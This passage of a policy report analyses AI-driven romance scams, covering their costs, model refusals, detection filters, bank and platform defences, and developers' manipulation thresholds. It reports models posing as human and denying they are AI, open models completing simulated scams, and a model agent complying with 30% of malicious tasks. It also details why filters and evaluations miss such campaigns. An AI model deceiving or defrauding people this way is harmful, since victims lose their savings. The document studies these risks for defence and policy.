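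The figures probably miss some AI deception. A person who spent $40 on coins to chat with an invented woman may never find out that she didn't exist, and so have no reason to call the FBI. Romance-baiting victims usually do find out, because their money disappears. Automated schemes that take a little from many people could therefore grow considerably without appearing in crime statistics.

None of these sources compares results with and without language models, which is necessary to measure uplift. The best chance to do so may come when police seize a scam company's records. Date Bait's managers kept daily accounts of each victim and tracked performance by department. If another company kept similar records both before and after its workers got chatbots, investigators could compare how much money each worker brought in. They would still have to account for other changes, such as new scripts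 or a switch to richer targets.

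## What limits such campaigns?

In 2025, cost still discouraged criminals from automating a whole campaign, but models are now cheap enough that cost is a weak obstacle. The most capable commercial models refuse some requests, but a criminal can turn to an open model, which its developer publishes for anyone to run and modify. Beyond conversation, a scammer also needs accounts that platforms don't ban, a face for video calls, and a way to collect money before a bank freezes it.

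### Is a model cheaper than a coerced worker?

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues in 2025 that the main reason scam compounds hadn't automated trust-building was that coerced labour still cost less than paid access to a model. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) tests whether models are now cheaper. The researchers built a simulated online environment linking a dating site, a social network and a webmail service. According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), they gave 19 models ten attempts each to run a romance scam there. A run was complete when the agent emailed a request for a bank transfer with payment details.

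The agents got that far in 21 runs, or 11%. All 21 used open models, and at least three models must have succeeded, since none had more than ten attempts. Frontier models (the most capable commercial ones) generally stopped earlier, which the researchers attribute to their safety features. Very small models couldn't do the task. Medium-sized open models were capable enough to finish it and didn't refuse.

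The researchers set the models' costs against a budget for human scam labour and conclude that these open models make a scam more than 90% cheaper. A successful run used about $0.20 of computing, and the average run about $0.30. If that average covers all 190 runs, each completed scam cost:

190 × $0.30 / 21 ≈ $2.71

A criminal wouldn't keep paying for models that refuse or fail, so their cost would be closer to the lower figures.

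The experiment doesn't show how many people would pay, because the researchers programmed the profiles to comply. Wary people would also take longer to win over, which would cost more. Still, long conversations can be cheap. Chatterbox, the scambaiting system described earlier, cost about 20 cents in computing per scammer, and many of its conversations lasted more than a week.

The cost of human labour per target is harder to estimate, because it depends on how many people a worker handles at once. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar. He had four days to make each victim fall in love, and said he chatted with more than 100 people at the same time. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in a month, using software built with American companies' AI models.

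Suppose a syndicate spent $1,000 a month (an invented figure) to keep one trapped worker. If he spent four days on each group of 100 people, he would contact 750 people in a 30-day month, at $1.33 each. A model that did the same work for $0.20 per person would cut the cost by 85%, but would save only about a dollar per target. A syndicate that already has buildings, guards and trapped workers might not rush to change its system for that saving.

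Gressel and colleagues note that models can scale up a scam without the physical footprint that exposes compounds to raids. A small group with a few computers would need no dormitories and no protection from local officials. Cheap models may therefore do more to help newcomers run long scams than to increase what existing syndicates earn.

### When is a target worth pursuing?

A target is worth pursuing when the probability of success (p) times the expected takings from a success (T) exceeds the cost of contact (C), which here includes all the conversation that follows:

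p × T > C, which means T > C / p

This is Herley's rule from the start, except that T counts the money before subtracting costs. The table applies the rule to invented numbers.

| Who runs the conversation | Cost per target | Success rate | Takings needed per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human worker | $500 | 1% | $50,000 |
| Model, equally persuasive | $50 | 1% | $5,000 |
| Model, half as persuasive | $50 | 0.5% | $10,000 |
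| Model, a tenth as persuasive | $50 | 0.1% | $50,000 |

Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Romance scams surged again last year* (2026) reports that the average Australian loss to a romance scam in 2025 was just over A$8,500, or roughly US$6,000. If 1% of targets lost that much, a scammer would take in about $60 per target, which would cover a campaign that costs $50 per target but not one that costs $500. Lower costs would therefore make it worthwhile to pursue people with a few thousand dollars to lose, whom a scammer paying for weeks of labour would have dropped.

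That gain disappears if the model is much less persuasive than the worker it replaces. In the last row, a tenfold drop in the success rate cancels out the tenfold saving. No published experiment has measured how often an agent gets large sums from real people, so it is unclear which row is closest to reality.

*I Do Intend to Deliver*, the study of simulated furniture sales, gives three ways for an automated scam to make money: very cheap computing, targets who are likely to pay, or takings high enough to cover the failures. Its models used about 2.5 cents of computing per simulated payment. If real buyers paid a hundred times less often, the computing would still cost only about $2.50 per payment.

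### Refusals and message filters

Francis, Bright and Gallacher describe frontier models' safety features as robust to romance scams. But they used one set-up for all the models and didn't try to get around safeguards, so their test shows only that the models resisted a fairly plain attempt. Models have complied with other tasks. Most of the commercial models in the furniture test went along with the sale, and the studio behind the fake dating apps used Claude to play its personas.

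The UK's AI Security Institute tested refusals on a larger scale in *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, running more than 20,000 tests on 14 models. The tests covered romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Researchers scored each response on whether a criminal could use it directly, and 88.5% scored low. Only 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and nearly all of these came from open models with weakened or removed safeguards.

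Splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts got more help from models than asking openly, but the responses were still of limited use. Larger and newer models were not consistently more helpful to criminals, and AISI concludes that safety training matters more than capability. But the test measured help for a human fraudster, who can fill in whatever the model leaves out. An agent working alone has to do everything, which is probably why very small models failed in *Cheap Date?* even when nothing made them refuse.

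A long campaign also gives a model less to refuse, because much of it is friendly small talk, and a model that wouldn't write small talk would be useless for ordinary conversation. Filters that check finished messages have the same problem. Gressel and colleagues tested three popular ones, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation API, and none flagged any of the romance-baiting dialogues. The financial-crime blog Frank on Fraud (2025) reports that there were 250 dialogues, all synthetic.

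With no detections in 250 attempts, the true detection rate is unlikely to be much above 1%. The result shows that a company can't rely on general-purpose filters to detect romance scams. Detection may still be possible, because developers built these filters to catch other things, such as hate speech, harassment and sexual content.

Scams are rare among friendly conversations, so even an accurate specialised filter could flag more innocent chats than scams. Suppose that one long chat in 1,000 is a scam, and that a filter catches 90% of scams but wrongly flags 1% of innocent chats. Out of 100,000 chats, it would flag 90 of the 100 scams and 999 innocent conversations, so only about one flagged chat in 12 would be a scam. A flag might then be enough to justify a closer look, but not an automatic ban.

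Requiring a model to admit that it is an AI would help more, because a romance scam depends on a false identity from the first day. In 2025, however, Gressel and colleagues found that models from all the major companies would pose as human and deny being an AI when asked. The team later found that some newer models admit it under certain kinds of questioning. Criminals can still train an open model to keep posing as human.

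### Monitoring accounts

A developer can learn more from a customer's overall activity than from any one message. For example, a single customer might run hundreds of personas that all claim to be human and steer people towards the same website. Each persona could pass for role-play, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for running them all.

This kind of monitoring also has gaps. A developer sees only its own part of a scheme, as in the dating-app case, and can't see models that criminals run on their own computers. *Cheap Date?* found the most willing models among those that can be run this way. The number of accounts a developer bans doesn't show how many scams it prevents, because the operator may open another account or switch models.

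Dating sites and social networks can act against scammers whichever language model they use, but have little time to do so. According to Gressel and colleagues, scam workers encourage promising targets to move to an encrypted app, where the first platform's safeguards no longer apply. The site can therefore check mainly the opening messages, which are the least suspicious. An account's behavior may be more revealing than these messages, for instance if it contacts hundreds of strangers on its first day.

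Bans also cost scammers money. Gressel and colleagues report that scammers often set up profiles with identity documents costing $70 to $100. Suppose a profile costs $100. If it reaches 100 people before the platform bans it, it adds $1 to the cost of each target, which is more than the average agent run cost in *Cheap Date?*. If the ban comes after one person, the profile adds $100 per target, and at a 1% success rate, the scammer would need more than $10,000 from each person who pays in order to break even.

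Once models make conversation nearly free, the speed of these bans could affect a scammer's costs more than the price of the model. Fake accounts may also be getting cheaper to run. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from the company Human Security that AI is making it much easier to start a phone farm, a collection of phones that lets one operator control many accounts. Human Security sells protection against this kind of fraud, so it has a commercial interest in the warning.

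### Stopping the payment

A bank may be the last organisation able to prevent a loss. It has to recognise a scam when its own customer is making the payment, though it doesn't need to know whether a person or a model wrote the messages. Satyam and colleagues explain that this is difficult because the victim of an authorised payment scam logs in as usual, from their own device and with the right password, so the signs that banks use to spot a stolen account look normal.

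Delaying the first large payment to a new recipient would give the customer time to reflect or ask a friend. In the break-even rule, the delay lowers the probability of success, and it can lower the takings if the scam comes to light before a second payment. But a delay works best against a rushed request. Someone who has trusted an online partner for two months may wait, and the scammer has had plenty of time to prepare answers to the bank's questions.

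In the mock phone scam described earlier, the strongest warning cut disclosure from 77% to 33%. If a bank's warning cut payments in the same proportion, a 1% success rate would fall to about 0.43%, and a scammer who spends $50 per target would need about $11,700 from each success instead of $5,000. That is a large effect, but a tenfold cut in costs would more than offset it. The estimate may be too optimistic, because the participants were protecting an invented company's secrets from a stranger, while a romance-scam victim would have to believe a bank over someone they love.

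Banks may also lack a financial reason to intervene. Satyam and colleagues cite a US Senate investigation into the three largest banks that own Zelle, a payment service. In 2023, those banks reimbursed victims of authorised payment scams only 12% of the time. For unauthorised fraud the figure was 38%, down from 62% in 2019. If customers usually bear the loss, a bank saves little money by delaying payments and annoys its honest customers.

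Once a victim has sent money, speed matters most. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System*, Kim, Gim and colleagues (2026), a team that includes members of South Korea's national police, note that criminals often withdraw the money before a bank freezes the account. They attribute much of the delay to manual analysis and poor coordination between institutions. Their proposed system connects scam detection, public warnings, emergency reports to banks, and police investigations. They developed it with 37 experts and 185,300 scam cases.

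The small models trained on police data did over 10% better than commercial models on the system's tasks. But summarising long emergency reports, a step meant to help banks freeze accounts sooner, was still difficult. The tests measured how well the models handled text, so they don't show how much sooner an account would be frozen or how much money victims would get back.

Some tools try to warn targets before they send money. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) describes a chatbot that reads a message or conversation and tells the user which stage of a romance scam it resembles. The paper notes that victims often keep quiet out of embarrassment, so a private tool could reach people who wouldn't ask their family. However, they would have to be suspicious enough to use it, and the participants in the week-long experiment rarely were.

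### Wasting the scammer's time and computing

The email scambaiting system described earlier obtained details of scammers' accounts in 17.7% of its attempts. This is one of the few measured results for any defence in real use, but it doesn't measure the losses prevented, and a syndicate with a good supply of accounts can replace the ones it loses.

*Your Token Is Gone* (Xing, Wang and Yu, 2026) proposes a defence against automated scammers. The system, TokenTrap, replies to a suspected AI scammer with harmless requests that take a lot of computing, such as advanced mathematics followed by repeated checks and revisions. The paper measures the extra work in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and companies usually charge for. Over 50 rounds, the requests made a single agent use 2,487 times as many tokens as it would have without them. Two designs that combine several agents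 used 1,616 and 568 times as many.

These multiples overstate the damage. In one 15-round test, a group of agents used 249,813 tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost the scammer 25 cents, about as much as an average run in *Cheap Date?*. Even if every target added this cost, a scammer with a 1% success rate would need only $25 more from each person who pays.

Xing and colleagues tested the method on agents they had set up, not on real scammers, and they acknowledge that a scammer could limit spending or end unprofitable chats. A persona that starts on advanced mathematics when asked would also reveal that it is a machine, which might help a target who has doubts more than wasting 25 cents of the scammer's money.

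### Work that still needs people

Live video remains a problem for an agent that can only write. Gressel and colleagues found that scam compounds handle the occasional video call with deepfake software or a brief appearance by a stand-in. Axios' *4 romance scams to watch out for this V-Day* (2026) also mentions fraudsters who recruit "models" and use deepfakes on live calls. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) reports that the dating-app studio hired people mainly for video calls. But if calls are rare, one person can appear for many personas, so video adds to a scammer's costs without requiring a hire for every conversation. A successful call is also weak proof that an online friend is who they claim to be.

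Fake investment platforms are no longer hard to obtain. One trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of one, with its source code, cost a little over $200. Collecting and hiding the proceeds is harder, although large syndicates have plenty of practice. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that scam-linked accounts laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency over four years, and that police catch fewer than 0.05% of the perpetrators. A newcomer who can rent a model for a few dollars would still need to find someone to launder the money, and would probably have to give them a share.

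In 2024, agents also had trouble taking money from a cooperative victim. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* reported an overall success rate of 36%, ranging from 20% to 60% depending on the scam. A bank transfer took 26 actions, and the bank's complicated website caused errors. In many of the other scams, most failures occurred because the agent misheard the victim. Agents have become much better at using websites since then, so these difficulties have probably shrunk.

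Syndicates also leave the final request for money to senior staff. This doesn't prove that a model couldn't make the request, since syndicates don't trust their ordinary workers with it either. An experienced fraudster may also get far more money from the same victim.

This split of work limits how much a syndicate can save. In the Myanmar division, replacing the 87% of staff who worked on the first two phases would cut the payroll by less than 87% if senior staff earn more, though it would also save on housing and guards. If a model let the division win the trust of ten times as many victims, the few people who extract the money would have ten times as many handovers. The syndicate would then have to train more specialists, let some victims go, or rely on the model to ask for the money.

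## Where have developers and regulators drawn the line?

Google has a formal threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a severe risk until April 2025, then dropped the category. The European Union expects makers of the most capable models to assess harmful manipulation, and it bans some manipulative uses of AI. Most of these rules address very large-scale harm, so a model could persuade thousands of people to hand over their savings without clearly crossing any developer's line.

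### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer requires extra safeguards. Google calls this a "critical capability level" in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). To set one, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so.

Google also sets a lower alert threshold, which triggers a closer look. In the hacking tests reported in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), for example, the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it over the alert threshold. But it couldn't complete any of 13 more realistic attacks from start to finish, so Google concluded that it was still below the critical level.

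When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google protects it more strictly against theft and adds safeguards such as monitoring or user verification. Before release, an internal body must also review a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Reaching a critical level doesn't necessarily block the release. Google can consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since Google's release would then add little risk.

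OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels of capability. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. One with "Critical" capability could open up new routes and needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI doesn't always wait for proof that a model has reached a given level. In August 2026, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

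### Google's level for manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework on 22 September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions with the model". These changes must also be likely to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

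The wording could cover a long campaign, because it includes behaviour and sets no limit on how long the interactions last, but the severe-harm condition narrows it a great deal. In April 2026, Google introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover weapons and risks from AI research and misaligned models, but not manipulation. A model that made fraud much worse without causing severe harm would therefore not reach any of Google's manipulation levels.

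Google calls its manipulation level exploratory and expects it may change substantially. It also argues against very costly security for models that reach the level, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. This argument is reasonable for mass propaganda, which journalists and rival campaigns can expose while it is happening, but weaker for romance fraud, where the slow pace helps the scammer and the victim often finds out only after the money is gone.

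### From a human study to a verdict

Google ran a study with 610 people in the UK to decide whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached the level. The study was an early version of the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. In it, 421 people talked to a model that was trying to persuade them and could use manipulative tactics, while the other 189 read information cards. Google compared how often people in each group changed their beliefs, signed a petition or donated.

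Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, but it did not do significantly better than the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that the results were not close to its alert thresholds and that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level.

Google didn't publish the alert thresholds for manipulation, so outsiders can't tell how far below them the model was. An odds ratio from a study like this also can't show how much harm to expect, because that depends on how many people an attacker could reach and how much each would lose, and the participants risked very little. Google's framework allows expert judgement to inform the decision, and for manipulation the decision must depend heavily on it.

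The comparison with the older model is weak evidence that manipulation hadn't improved. Suppose about half of people change their minds after talking to the older model. By the sample-size formula used earlier, even a study with 421 people per model would need a true difference of about

√(7.84 × 0.5 / 421) ≈ 0.10

or 10 percentage points, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the 421 people were split evenly between the two models, the difference would have to be about 14 points. A new model could be noticeably more persuasive than the last one and still pass as "no significant difference". If that happened with several releases in a row, the total change could be large, so comparing each model with a fixed baseline is safer than comparing it with its predecessor.

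Google also measured how often the models used manipulative tactics, partly in conversations with simulated users. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help the user reach a decision. This had little effect on Google's assessment, because the critical level is about misuse and Google relied mainly on how well the manipulation worked. That approach suits threats from criminals, but a model could become more manipulative towards ordinary users without getting closer to the critical level.

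The study also tested a less capable system than an attacker could build. Google's framework calls for testing models with the kinds of software that attackers would probably add, but the model in this study had instructions and a single conversation, without the memory and scheduling that kept the agent running in the week-long experiment. King wrote in March 2026 that Google DeepMind planned to study how agentic capabilities, audio, video and images affect manipulation.

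Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to harmful manipulation, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro, and includes testing by outside groups. Its evaluations of misuse safeguards cover only hacking and weapons. Google probably judged that Gemini 4 Argon had not reached the critical level for manipulation, since it would presumably have evaluated safeguards against manipulation too if the model had.

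### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, alongside hacking, weapons and model autonomy. It graded each from low to critical.

OpenAI's persuasion tests included games between two models, such as MakeMePay, the con-artist game mentioned earlier. In another, MakeMeSay, one model tries to get the other to say a secret codeword. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the manipulator may not say the codeword, and it loses if the other model guesses the word or hasn't said it after 15 turns.

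MakeMeSay tests a skill manipulators need: steering a conversation without revealing why. But the target loses nothing by saying the word, so its only reason to resist is the rules of the game. Both games also have the weaknesses of other tests with simulated victims.

OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for tracking a risk:

- There is a plausible way for the capability to lead to severe harm.
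- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm would be new, in the sense that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI said that persuasion doesn't meet the criteria for tracking, but didn't specify which ones it fails. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Instead of tracking persuasion, it pointed to its rules against using its products for political manipulation, its investigations of misuse, and its support for standards and laws on labelling AI-generated content.

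The severity condition is the most obvious obstacle for fraud. At the average Australian romance-scam loss of about US$6,000, it would take more than 33 million victims to cause even $200 billion in damage. Romance scams are old, but they could still meet the condition that the harm be new, because OpenAI counts a harm as new if nobody could previously cause it so cheaply, and models make conversation less expensive for scammers.

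The removal drew criticism. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory matter, or folding it into its other rules. OpenAI could have moved persuasion to its research categories, a list the same update created for risks that the company wanted to study but couldn't yet measure well. That would have made sense if the problem was immature science, but persuasion isn't on that list either.

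Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to a different change. The framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. This matters for manipulation too, because Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-4o almost never refused to argue for extreme harm after they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's own service.

### Manipulation returns as a legal category

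In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with new laws in California and the EU. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks it covers. The original framework remains in force, and OpenAI (2026) describes it as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

The new document sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes cases where a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The $6.3 billion Binance theft would meet that threshold if a model had run the sham job interviews, but it would fall far short of the hundreds of billions in the Preparedness Framework. Romance fraud would have trouble meeting either threshold because its losses are spread across many victims. At $6,000 each, a scam would need about 167,000 victims to reach $1 billion,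 and a regulator would have to count them all as one incident.

OpenAI gives three detailed levels of risk for hacking, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to monitor how people use its models rather than test for manipulation before release. Its description of the risk focuses mainly on campaigns to sway public opinion, such as influence operations and election interference, so fraud against individuals fits the category only marginally.

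Monitoring makes some sense because a two-month campaign leaves a trail across many conversations, while a pre-release test has to fit in the time between one model and the next. But monitoring starts only once people are using the model, and OpenAI hasn't said how much manipulation it would have to find through monitoring before adding stronger safeguards.

The Preparedness Framework does mention social engineering in one of its research categories, "Long-range Autonomy". This is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". It is closer to a long manipulation campaign than anything in OpenAI's manipulation category, but the deception counts only as a step towards one of the harms that OpenAI tracks. An agent that befriended an engineer to break into a power company would be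 relevant, but one that befriended a widow to take her pension would not.

### Other developers

xAI tests for harmful manipulation with MakeMeSay. Grok 4.20 won 8% of games against a small older model, down from 13% for Grok 4. xAI concludes that Grok 4.20 doesn't pose significant risks from advanced persuasion, because it did badly at a particularly simple test.

The game is weak evidence about fraud, although a model that can't win a simple game is unlikely to be a skilled manipulator. The newer model scored lower despite doing better on most of xAI's other capability tests, so the game may depend on quirks that have little to do with general ability. xAI's card also doesn't give a score that would trigger extra safeguards. The same card has a result more relevant to criminal use. When researchers gave Grok 4.20 openly malicious tasks as an agent, including fraud and harassment, it went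 along with 30% of them, although it refused nearly all harmful requests in ordinary chat. xAI may have improved on this, because a later model, Grok 4.7, refused or warned the buyer in all 120 of the simulated furniture sales.

Akbulut and colleagues list Anthropic and Meta among the developers whose public documents refer to harmful manipulation or related ideas. A reference in a model card commits a company to much less than a threshold does, because the company doesn't have to act on any result. Anthropic's threat reports, described earlier, don't serve as a threshold either, because they respond to manipulation that has already happened.

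### European law

The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices, whoever carries them out. It also requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including manipulation. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can do so.

The Code covers four main risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, restates them in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code. The template defines harmful manipulation as deliberately distorting what "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" think or do, using methods that include persuasion, deception and messages tailored to the individual.

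This is broader than OpenAI's focus on public opinion, because it covers a campaign against one person if that person is important enough. The emails inviting American officials to paid consultations would probably qualify. A scam against a retired teacher would not, unless the same system targeted enough people to count as a large population. The fake dating apps reached at least 25,000 people in two weeks, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

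In METR's template, a company defines levels for each main risk, including at least one beyond what its models can currently do. OpenAI's public document has no such level for manipulation, which suggests that companies are finding it much harder to define a dangerous level of manipulation than of hacking. The omission doesn't prove that OpenAI breached the Code, because the document is only a summary of the framework OpenAI uses for the Code, and METR's template isn't an official interpretation.

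Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only when the practice causes or is likely to cause "significant harm". It doesn't require many victims. Losing your life savings to an AI agent is surely significant harm, so a single successful campaign could be enough.

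Article 5's significant-harm condition excludes some manipulation that researchers care about. A chatbot that uses guilt to keep someone talking for an extra ten minutes damages their autonomy, which El-Sayed and colleagues would call process harm, but it probably doesn't harm them significantly in the legal sense. Akbulut and colleagues also note that small harms to many individuals could add up to a large harm to society, but it would be hard to apply Article 5 to a company whose product slightly harmed each of a million users.

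Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to companies such as Google and OpenAI, but not to a scam syndicate that has downloaded an open model. Article 5 is enforced mostly by national authorities, and its ban is unlikely to deter a syndicate that is already breaking fraud law. European enforcement could have more effect on businesses that operate openly, such as an app studio that sells conversations with invented people.

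### Could a long campaign cross any of these lines?

The table compares what each rule or test covers. "Efficacy" here includes any measure of results, and "propensity" means how often a model tries to manipulate.

| Line | One conversation or many | Typical person or chosen target | Efficacy or propensity | Assumes a human attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's critical level | Either in the wording, one in the Gemini 3 Pro study | Not specified, but the study measures averages | Mainly efficacy | Yes |
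| OpenAI's manipulation category | Coordinated campaigns | Mainly the public | No level defined | Mostly |
| OpenAI's Long-range Autonomy | Many steps | Whoever the attack requires | Ability to succeed | No |
| xAI's MakeMeSay test | One, up to 15 turns | Another model | Efficacy | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Either | Large populations or important decision-makers | Both can be relevant | Not always |
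| AI Act, Article 5 | Either | Anyone | Actual or likely harm | No |

If an agent befriended 10,000 ordinary people over six weeks and 100 of them sent it $6,000 each, it would take $600,000 without a human operator and pass all four tests set out at the start. Article 5 is the only line in the table it would clearly cross, and by then the victims would have lost their money.

The agent might be well below Google's critical level because $600,000 is unlikely to count as severe harm. A bigger problem is that Google's study couldn't have detected the ability in the first place. Imagine that the study had somehow included the same six weeks and the same request for money. With a success rate of 1%, about four of the 421 people who dealt with the model would have paid. If nobody in the group of 189 paid, the probability of all four payments landing in the larger group by chance would be:

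(421 / 610)⁴ ≈ 0.23

Google would have found no significant effect from a model that could run a profitable scam.

A different target can matter more than a more capable model. If the same agent spent six weeks on one government minister and obtained a secret, the Code's definition would cover it, even though a study of average participants would still show no effect. To catch such cases before release, a developer would have to test whether its model can identify susceptible people and adapt to them, as well as how much it influences the average person.

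## What capability would change the threat models?

A threat model describes who might attack, how they would do it, and what must be true for the attack to cause serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, advises companies to write each threat model as a concrete scenario covering the attacker, the weaknesses they exploit, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. It also recommends identifying the stages where AI would help the attacker most.

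The critical stage of a manipulation campaign depends on the attacker. A fraud gang needs to get money from ordinary people without hiring more staff. A spy or hacker who targets a few people with critical access, such as system administrators, software maintainers, laboratory staff or officials, needs to avoid suspicion long enough to win their trust. An AI system manipulating people for its own aims would have to start deceiving them without instructions and hide this from its operator. A new model could make one of these threats much worse while barely affecting the others.

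### Fraud on a far larger scale

Criminals already use models in long scams, so the threat changes only if fraud grows far beyond its present size. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* cites an FBI total of $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024, from 859,532 complaints about many kinds of online crime. Suppose that AI-run romance scams added the same amount again in a year, at the $6,000 per victim used earlier:

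$16.6 billion / $6,000 ≈ 2.8 million victims

If 1% of targets paid, agents would have to pursue about 277 million people, slightly more than the adult population of the United States. If 0.1% paid, they would have to pursue about a third of the world's population. The estimate is rough, because scammers can try the same person twice and some victims lose far more than $6,000. But it shows that lowering the cost of conversation can't expand fraud indefinitely, because the success rate and the supply of reachable people eventually become the main limits.

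The threat models would therefore change if an agent could get large payments from strangers, at a success rate close to that of experienced scammers, without handing the target over to a human. An agent that only builds trust would still depend on a syndicate's few senior staff to get the payment.

Seized records from a small operation could be better evidence of this capability than total losses, which can rise for other reasons. The records would have to show that victims talked to AI agents for weeks and then paid thousands of dollars, and include logs showing that no person wrote the request for money. An earlier sign would be scam companies that stop recruiting chat workers while their income holds steady. The network around Poipet was still advertising for "chatters" when OpenAI investigated it in 2026.

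### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

The highest achievable success rate depends partly on whether persuasion has a natural limit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in October 2023 that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who is much more sceptical about persuasion in general, argues in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* that people are fairly good at resisting claims that conflict with what they know or come from someone with an obvious motive to mislead them.

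Field evidence from politics supports Mercier's view. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American election campaigns and estimated that campaign contact had, on average, no effect on whom people voted for in general elections. In experiments, conversations with AI have moved opinions by ten points or more, but those effects mostly fade over the following months, and the effects on actions that require a sacrifice are smaller.

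People also hear from many other sources. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown, partly because people who want misinformation can already find plenty of it. A fraud target hears warnings from friends, news reports and perhaps a bank employee. Scammers try to cut off these sources by asking for secrecy, but they rarely control everything a person reads or hears.

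The International AI Safety Report 2026 takes a position between these two. According to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report finds that AI-generated content measurably changes beliefs in experiments, and that models with more computing power change them more. It also finds little evidence so far of AI manipulating people at scale.

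People who worry about very strong persuasion can accept most of these findings, because the findings describe average effects and a scammer in Herley's model needs only the few people who pay. Carlini and colleagues emphasize scale, while El-Sayed and colleagues emphasize a model's persistence and its ability to adapt to each reply.

Persistence is effective only if people who refuse once might agree later. Suppose an agent asks someone for money every week for six months, with a 1% chance of success each time. If each request is a fresh chance, the probability of at least one success is:

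1 − 0.99²⁶ ≈ 23%

Suppose instead that 1% of people would agree to the first request and the rest would always refuse. Then six months of asking would achieve no more than one week. Real people probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Romance-baiting teams drop targets who keep expressing doubts, which suggests that experienced scammers don't expect patience to overcome scepticism. But the teams also have to pay for each extra week of a worker's time, while an agent could keep trying for almost nothing.

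The evidence on adaptation is also mixed. In the largest experiment on personalised persuasion, tailoring a conversation to the participant added less than half a point. An operation with thousands of conversations could also adapt by learning which approaches work and changing its methods for everyone. The studio behind the fake dating apps already tracked which users suspected a bot. No published study shows how much this learning improves results.

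A ceiling on average persuasion would therefore offer little protection to the people scammers select. It would be more reassuring for an election, where small changes in a few people's opinions rarely decide the result. Researchers could help settle the dispute over persistence with a long experiment that repeats a small request at intervals and records whether new people agree each time. If almost everyone who ever agrees does so at the first request, persistence is much less dangerous than feared.

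### What patience achieved at XZ Utils

An attacker who needs one particular person can't switch to someone more gullible. The XZ Utils case shows how much such an attacker can gain through years of patient work. XZ Utils is free compression software included in most versions of the Linux operating system, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of its maintenance.

In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin useful improvements to the code. In 2022, other accounts, which investigators widely suspect belonged to the same operation, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to share control of the project. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including the power to publish new versions. Early in 2024, Jia Tan released versions containing a hidden backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on affected machines.

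Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March 2024 after noticing that logins on a test system took about half a second too long. The altered versions had reached some test releases of Linux but not most of the computers that depend on it. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. There is no evidence that AI was involved, and the campaign began before ChatGPT existed.

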